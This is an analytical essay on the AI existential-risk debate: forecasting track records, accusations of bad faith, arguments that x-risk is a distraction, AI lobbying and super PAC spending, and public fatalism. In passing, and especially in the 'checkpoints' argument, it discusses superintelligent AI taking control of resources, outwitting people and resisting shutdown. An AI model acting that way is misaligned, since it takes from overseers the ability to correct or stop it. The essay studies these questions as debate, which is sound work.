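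Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

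The correlations between accuracy on these near-term questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared more recent forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

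AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who had predicted this, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

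Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters but still too cautious on other tests. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers a computer can check. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

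Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, so this is partly a self-assessment. But Todd reports misses as well as successes, and many of the results are test scores that leave little room for interpretation. A bigger limitation is that most of the forecasts were about a single trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters who expected it to slow again were wrong on many questions at once. These related misses are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of unrelated ones would be.

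Forecasters have responded to the surprise. Over the nine months to spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on a panel the institute runs raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

### Where the concerned have been wrong

The concerned have made bad predictions too. In 2016 Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read scans so well that radiology would no longer be a profession. There are still plenty of radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but read scans. Townhall, a conservative outlet, takes the mistake as a reason to distrust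 calls for strict regulation of AI. But the mistake was about the job market, and Hinton made it years before he began warning the public about extinction.

The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists other missed forecasts. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it to be writing 90% of code by then. Both have warned about existential risk and run AI companies, and either fact might explain why their forecasts were too early. The site collects only the most prominent predictions, which are not a fair sample of what concerned people believe.

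Some people concerned about AI risk expected AGI too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast that put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* praises most of the forecast's assumptions but judges its conclusion about twenty years too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has revised his forecast in both directions. His median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in early 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026.

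The last of these changes made news because Kokotajlo had co-written *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast progress. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* argues that newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing an old mode (the single most likely year for AGI) with a new median (the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving). It adds that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. But Kokotajlo did agree in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

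Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the end of 2025 with the results. Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best AI system got 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual 0.625%.

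In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus endorses a much harsher verdict on the concerned, quoting the writer Casey Mock, who calls their predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock mainly objects that they treat politicians as sensible people who respond to careful arguments. The survey supports this a little, since its respondents overestimated how much the public would care. But their forecasts of what AI would be able to do in 2025 were fairly accurate, which doesn't fit the claim that nearly all their predictions were wrong.

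### Does faster progress mean more danger?

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate how dangerous a sufficiently capable AI would be. The probability of extinction by 2100 depends on at least two others: the chance that AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone, and the chance that it does so if it can. Superforecasters could have put the first much too low and still been right about the second.

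In a survey after the tournament, the organizers told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was only half the experts' estimate without it. The comparison is rough, because the later question didn't specify that AI caused the extinction. Still, it suggests that most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, a question that can't be resolved with test scores.

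Faster progress could also affect the second probability, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control AI and governments would have less time to write rules. But AI systems might also help with safety research, as some tournament participants argued.

Epoch AI's 421 respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert knowledge. Because this forecast is more closely connected to danger, it is better evidence that people underestimated a danger, and it comes from a group that was already worried. But the rating measures what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without anyone being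 harmed.

Skeptics can point out that AI has changed more than everyday life has. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. This counts against people who expected large economic effects by now, but it is much weaker evidence against existential risk. Most people concerned about that risk expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and would have expected life to look fairly normal until those systems exist.

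How much skeptics should update depends on why they were skeptical. Someone who put the risk near zero because they thought AI would never do advanced mathematics has lost their main reason and should raise their estimate. Someone who expects people to keep control of even very capable systems has learned much less from AI's progress in mathematics. The concerned should also be careful about what they conclude from their correct forecasts, since predicting a FrontierMath score correctly is hardly evidence that an AI system would resist shutdown.

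More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, but both groups could still argue that their extinction forecasts were right.

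## Bad-faith argument and attacks on an opponent's motives

Since nobody can check a forecast of extinction, people often question the forecaster's honesty instead. Some skeptics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to impress investors, and some people worried about AI risk say that skeptics deny the danger to protect profits. Both accusations imply that the accused don't believe what they say, which is a more serious charge than saying that a motive has unconsciously distorted their reasoning.

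### What would show bad faith

Bad faith is arguing for a purpose other than the truth while pretending otherwise. A bad argument or a false claim isn't enough to show it. Sincere people often reason badly, and a liar can make a valid argument. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong, but nothing suggests that he doubted it.

A statement or action is evidence of bad faith only if a sincere speaker would be less likely to produce it than an insincere one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive who calls an AI system safe is arguing in bad faith. Learning that the executive owns shares in the company should barely change this figure, because honest executives own shares too. But an insincere executive might be 50 times more likely than a sincere one to call the same system dangerous in an internal email, so finding such an email would raise the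 figure to about 93%. Private evidence of this kind exposed ExxonMobil, whose scientists had confirmed that fossil fuels were warming the planet while its publicity cast doubt on it.

When someone's position changes with their interests, that is weaker evidence of bad faith than if they tell two audiences opposite things in the same week or give a reason they are unlikely to believe. A professor who joins an AI company and stops worrying about AI risk may have been swayed by the money, but may also have learned something there, or taken the job because the worry had already faded.

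In early 2026, an American campaign ad attacked Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written an AI safety law. It criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). But the ad came from an affiliate of Leading the Future, whose backers include Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, as Wright (2026) reports in *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*. Lonsdale had said on television that "crazy populists" were threatening AI with a patchwork of rules and had to be stopped. Bores replied that he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract. Current and former Palantir employees called the ad highly deceptive because the company had been much less involved with ICE when he worked there, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*.

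The group's backers may sincerely think laws like Bores's do harm. But it is hard to believe they opposed him because he had worked for Palantir, the reason the ad gave voters. Donors don't necessarily approve each ad, so the ad is better evidence about the group than about Lonsdale.

### Hype, film plots and name-calling

Critics often call warnings about AI a form of marketing. Timnit Gebru has described talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. An October 2026 essay in Prospect argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions could end the world. It adds that these men now seem to believe the myth. If they do, their warnings are sincere, even if they also help sales.

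Marketing doesn't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to criticize the industry freely, and many academics share his concern. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers said OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted people to hear about the danger would have little reason to do this, though it might welcome vague warnings about future systems while suppressing specific complaints about its own.

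Critics also accuse companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". The policies companies ask for are some evidence of their intentions. In September 2026 executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Critics had predicted that company leaders would push for self-regulation. But Futurism reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had blamed "doomers" for turning the public against AI. Nvidia got the same deal as the others, so companies evidently don't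 need to warn of extinction to get self-regulation.

Some critics respond to film plots instead of the argument for AI risk. The Prospect essay traces the fear of AI from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. It says the question today is whether AI is conscious, and points out that few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that it is. But the usual argument for existential risk doesn't depend on consciousness. This looks more like a misunderstanding than bad faith.

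Other critics attack the people who warn about AI risk. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, then apologized for the personal attack.

People worried about AI risk do much the same when they call skeptics deniers, as in the headline of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The word suggests that skeptics reject an established fact, but experts still disagree enormously about the risk. The article itself offers evidence, mainly recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies, and a skeptic can assess it while ignoring the headline.

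PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, suggests in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that those who accuse people worried about AI of hype or of running a cult may be acting out of fear and denial. It says the correct explanation for the warnings is that AI is dangerous, which is what skeptics dispute. Anyone who reasons this way can treat every objection as a symptom of fear or denial. PauseAI does ask readers to be kind to skeptics, and it also answers the accusations with facts, such as that many of the scientists giving warnings have nothing to gain. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said it was hard on the ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous. Bengio was well placed to describe his own motives but was guessing about those of other researchers.

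### Three popular arguments, step by step

Calling existential risk a distraction can be an attack on someone's motives or an argument. Swoboda and colleagues restated this argument and two other popular ones as premises and conclusions, which are shortened here.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | (1) Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets company heads dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI. (2) If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. | Talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. |
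| Human frailty | (1) AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness or malice. (2) Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk. (3) There are other good reasons to reduce them. (4) If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. | There is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. |
| Checkpoints | (1) A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. For example, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs and fail to shut it down. (2) People can intervene at every checkpoint. | People can prevent the catastrophe. |

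The distraction argument is weakest at its first premise, which says that talk of existential risk causes the four effects. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Politicians haven't always behaved as the premise predicts. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

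The human frailty argument fails most clearly at its last premise. People may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter most, and they can work on takeover risk and human failings at the same time. The first premise is also doubtful, because researchers working separately could each act responsibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call their lack of coordination a human failing, but if every accident counts as a human failing, the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

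The checkpoints argument is weakest where it claims that people can intervene every time. Swoboda and colleagues think the best opportunity comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. To use it, people would have to recognize that a system was about to become dangerous, and competitors would have to agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues have less hope for the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence could outwit people. That concern has less force against a skeptic who expects AI to improve gradually, and therefore expects weaker systems to try to outwit people and fail first.

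### Do extinction stories reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction argument on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

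Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
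| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Too uncertain to count as an effect once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

If extinction stories distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. The only fall was in the second study, where it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

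This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence against the distraction argument as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions after a single reading, while many critics worry about how lawmakers spend their time or which research gets funded. A legislature has limited time for AI, even if its members can worry about many problems at once.

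In 2023, the claim that existential risk is a distraction was plausible, and nobody had yet tested it this way. Even if the claim is false, people who made it then were honestly mistaken unless they had reason to know better.

### When a speaker's motive matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A skeptic who cited his job to dismiss the paper's verdict that all three arguments fail would be making this mistake. Uuk's job doesn't affect whether people can intervene at every checkpoint, a premise readers can judge for themselves.

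A speaker's motive is relevant when a listener has to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company's head would call it safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the head's assurance that it is safe should raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to 54%. The same statement from an independent auditor who is right nine times out of ten should raise it to 90%. But if the company's head calls the system unsafe, the listener should be 80% sure that it is unsafe, because the head would rarely say so without good reason.

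Claims that go against the speaker's apparent leanings deserve extra weight. When Hoes announced the results of the headline experiments, she described existential risk as "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this phrase totally inappropriate, but accepts the finding because any bias Hoes had would have been against it.

Company leaders who warn of danger while building AI are harder to judge, because it isn't clear whether the warning helps or hurts them. It can hurt them by attracting regulators and upsetting employees, in which case it resembles an admission and deserves extra weight. It can also help them by suggesting to investors that the product is immensely powerful, and to the public that the company is responsible. If a leader would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is almost no evidence of danger.

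Some people think that leaders who truly believed their warnings would stop building AI. In a victory speech in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that tech titans "build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. A leader could answer that others would build it anyway and take less care. That answer is convenient, but it could also be true, and it doesn't show whether the leader is sincere, because a cynic would give it too. If such a leader argues that a capable system would resist being switched off, their motives don't make the argument any better or worse.

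### Skepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considered how skepticism about superintelligence might become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, meant to improve understanding of the subject, from politicized skepticism, voiced in public for some other purpose. The classic example is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s told the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven, so that governments would have no grounds to act. Fossil fuel and chemical companies later used the same strategy.

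Baum thought AI was well suited to this strategy. Companies could lose a lot of money to regulation, and many computer scientists already had sincere doubts that a publicity campaign could use. The uncertainty would also be hard to remove, since nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence is catastrophic. Some academics had a further motive, because the field had lost its funding after earlier disappointments and talk of superintelligence might raise expectations too high again. Baum also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise that they care about nature.

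Politicized skepticism isn't always in bad faith, because a person can sincerely doubt the risk and say so openly to stop a law. Baum speculated that Steven Pinker may have dismissed superintelligence to support a broader story of human progress, but conceded that Pinker's motives are undocumented.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicized skepticism, and no advertising campaigns or other expensive operations. AI companies and their backers now spend heavily on politics.

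### Lobbying and campaign spending in 2025 and 2026

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying that year and Anthropic spent $3.1 million. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, exceeding its total for 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

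POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those months. Much of this lobbying had little to do with extinction. Anthropic's topics included children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centers' electricity.

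Companies and their leaders also funded rival networks of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
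| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, other safety advocates |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores lost. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran for safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

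Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, wrongly told POGO in October that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. By October 20, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on congressional races, compared with about $34 million by Leading the Future, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Steinhauser may have exaggerated for effect or not known the figures, and we can't tell which from one false statement.

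### Interest or bad faith?

Nearly all this spending shows only that companies have a stake in which laws pass. They are open about wanting favorable laws, and an honest company would lobby for them too. The two networks also want different laws, so their spending doesn't show that the industry as a whole is hiding the danger or exaggerating it.

Some of the campaigning looks like bad faith. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Networks that back candidates in both parties to get the AI laws they want are hiding their purpose when they tell voters that the issue is Trump. Public First's side isn't much more open, since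 two of its committees are named "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", neither of which mentions AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future has also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Bleeding the Future, a site run by the group's opponents, makes a more serious allegation in *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*. It alleges that, to discredit real activists, Leading the Future ran a fake activist account named "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence. That would be a clear case of bad faith if it were proven.

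These cases are about how groups win elections, not whether they believe what they say about existential risk. The tobacco industry cast doubt on the science, but the ads about ICE and MAGA did not mention AI. There is no comparable evidence here of a prominent skeptic privately admitting that the danger is real, or of a prominent person who warns about the danger privately admitting that it is invented. Such evidence could still emerge. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If their internal records become public, people can compare what the companies said about the danger with what they believed.

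## Accepting the risk without acting on it

Many people who think AI could be catastrophic do nothing about it. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". It found that 53% thought AI was very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (34%) to destroy humanity (the parts don't add up because of rounding). Even more people, 63%, expected AI to become too advanced for humans to control.

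Yet hardly any Americans name AI as the country's top problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, only 1% named computers or technology in August and September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, in what the organizers called the largest AI safety protest yet.

More people say AI matters when a pollster puts it on a list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In an AP-NORC poll reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new AI laws, half as many as wanted it to prioritize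 the cost of living. But these voters may not have been thinking about extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters lean toward worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

SmarterArticles overstates its case when it concludes that public alarm has changed nobody's behavior. In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Wanting the government to act is a normal response to a danger that one person can't reduce. The polls about beliefs also surveyed different people from the polls about priorities, so they can't show how many of those who expect a catastrophe are doing something about it.

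Far more people accept the risk than act on it, and there are at least four possible reasons. People may not really believe what they told the pollster. They may believe it but feel no fear, because the danger seems remote. They may be afraid but see nothing useful to do, or they may think that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. More evidence of danger might move someone who only half believes in it, but it gives no new reason to act to someone who thinks the outcome can't be changed.

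### How firmly people hold the belief

Some of the YouGov respondents' answers are hard to reconcile. While 63% thought AI would likely become too intellectually advanced to control, 61% thought it would likely never surpass human intelligence, so at least about a quarter must have held both views. And although 53% expected AI to destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

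The question encouraged casual answers. It had no deadline, so respondents could have been thinking of a risk centuries away, and the published results show no "not sure" option. Other wordings produce less alarm. When YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology would end the human race, 41% were concerned but only 14% were very concerned. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most participants rejected extreme negative statements about AI.

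The 20% who answered "very likely" are probably a better guide to the number of firm believers than the full 53%. But even 20% would be more than 50 million American adults, so shallow belief can explain only part of the gap.

### A danger that seems remote

In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) blames the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would be cheap and clean but have a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it, partly because the word "nuclear" reminds them of bombs and meltdowns. AI reminds them of a program that helps with everyday tasks. In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful.

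This is plausible, but Wiggins doesn't test it. If the problem is that advanced AI seems far off, telling people it is close should make them want more done about it. Menon and Zhang tried this in a survey of 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People who read about rapid progress in AI expected automation somewhat sooner and worried slightly more about unemployment, but their views on policy hardly changed.

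The survey was about jobs, and people might respond differently to the risk of extinction. A danger can also seem remote for reasons other than its date, such as being hard to picture. That is one reason *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms. Still, the survey result counts against the hope that shorter timelines alone will make people act.

### Fear with and without something to do

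The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model in the early 1990s to explain why frightening messages sometimes change behavior and sometimes don't. Witte's chapter *Generating Effective Risk Messages* sets it out in a diagram, which works roughly like this:

1. A person hears a warning and judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor or unlikely, they ignore it.
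2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider the recommended action. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).
3. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger by acting.
4. If either answer is no, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the person who warned them.

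A smoker who is frightened of cancer may quit if they have a workable way to do it, but one who is just as frightened and has failed to quit five times may decide that the statistics are exaggerated. By the same reasoning, a parent who thinks that AI may kill their children and that writing to Congress would achieve nothing has a strong incentive to think about something else.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when they came with high-efficacy messages, and produced the most defensive reactions when they came with low-efficacy ones. A larger review, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and also found that frightening messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. But it found no circumstances in which they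 backfired, whereas the model predicts that fear without efficacy makes some people defensive.

The two results may be compatible, because leaving out advice is different from telling people that nothing will work. *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes messages with no efficacy information from messages that cast doubt on the recommended action. A warning that AI is dangerous is the first kind, and a warning that AI will almost certainly kill everyone whatever we do is the second. The evidence that warnings don't backfire is therefore less reassuring about the second kind.

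Most of this research is about health, where people who follow the advice reduce their own risk. A driver who stops texting is safer that day, but a voter who writes to a senator about AI is safer only if many others do the same, the senator listens and the resulting law works. Someone who doubts that writing would help may be right, in which case their inaction needs no psychological explanation.

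In principle, denial and a realistic sense of powerlessness lead to different survey answers, because people in denial lower their estimate of the danger, while people who see no use in acting can still rate it as high. The YouGov respondents who expected AI to destroy humanity fit the second description better. Any respondents who had talked themselves out of the fear would be among the 47% who called the prediction unlikely, and there is no way to tell them from ordinary skeptics in the poll.

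Many Americans report feeling powerless over AI. In June 2025, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*. In another Pew survey, from February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, The Next Web reports. Neither survey included a question about whether people could do anything about extinction. But Bullock and colleagues interpret the link between trust in government and support for regulation to mean that people back rules when they think the government can make them work.

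### What research on climate fatalism suggests

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to it. In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith analyzed surveys from several countries and found that people who thought nobody could stop climate change were less willing to change their behavior or pay to reduce it.

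Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found that pessimism doesn't always keep people from acting. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), they reported that Americans who doubted that people would do enough about climate change were more likely to support climate policies and take political action. So were those who took hope from seeing others act. Support was lower among people who thought humans couldn't affect the outcome and among those who trusted God or nature to take care of it.

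These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax has a motive to decide it is too late for one to help. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of frightening messages with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Of the 11 approaches they tried, a "doom and gloom" message increased people's willingness to share climate information online the most. But none of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees.

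The difference between easy and demanding actions probably applies to AI as well. A frightening video about superintelligence might be widely shared without persuading many viewers to give up a weekend. The link between fatalism and inaction may also apply, but there is less reason to expect it to be equally strong. Climate damage comes in degrees, so there is always some harm left to prevent, while extinction either happens or doesn't. "It's too late" is therefore a more complete excuse for AI, though still a bad one if effort can reduce the probability of extinction from 20% to 19%. People who worry about the climate can also insulate their homes or fly less, but people who worry about AI have few similar options.

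Some people want AI slowed down even though they think it can't be, and this fatalism may stop them from working for the rules they want. In a reader poll described in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of 1,787 respondents wanted AI development to stop and 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed, but most of those who commented thought it was already too late. These readers chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the public. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found both a sense that advanced AI is inevitable and support for strong regulation.

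### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who build AI have their own version of fatalism, which usually takes this form:

1. If we don't build this system, someone else will build it at about the same time.
2. It would be at least as dangerous in their hands.
3. So our refusal wouldn't make anyone safer.

Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in a 2015 email, which later came out in a lawsuit, that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't.

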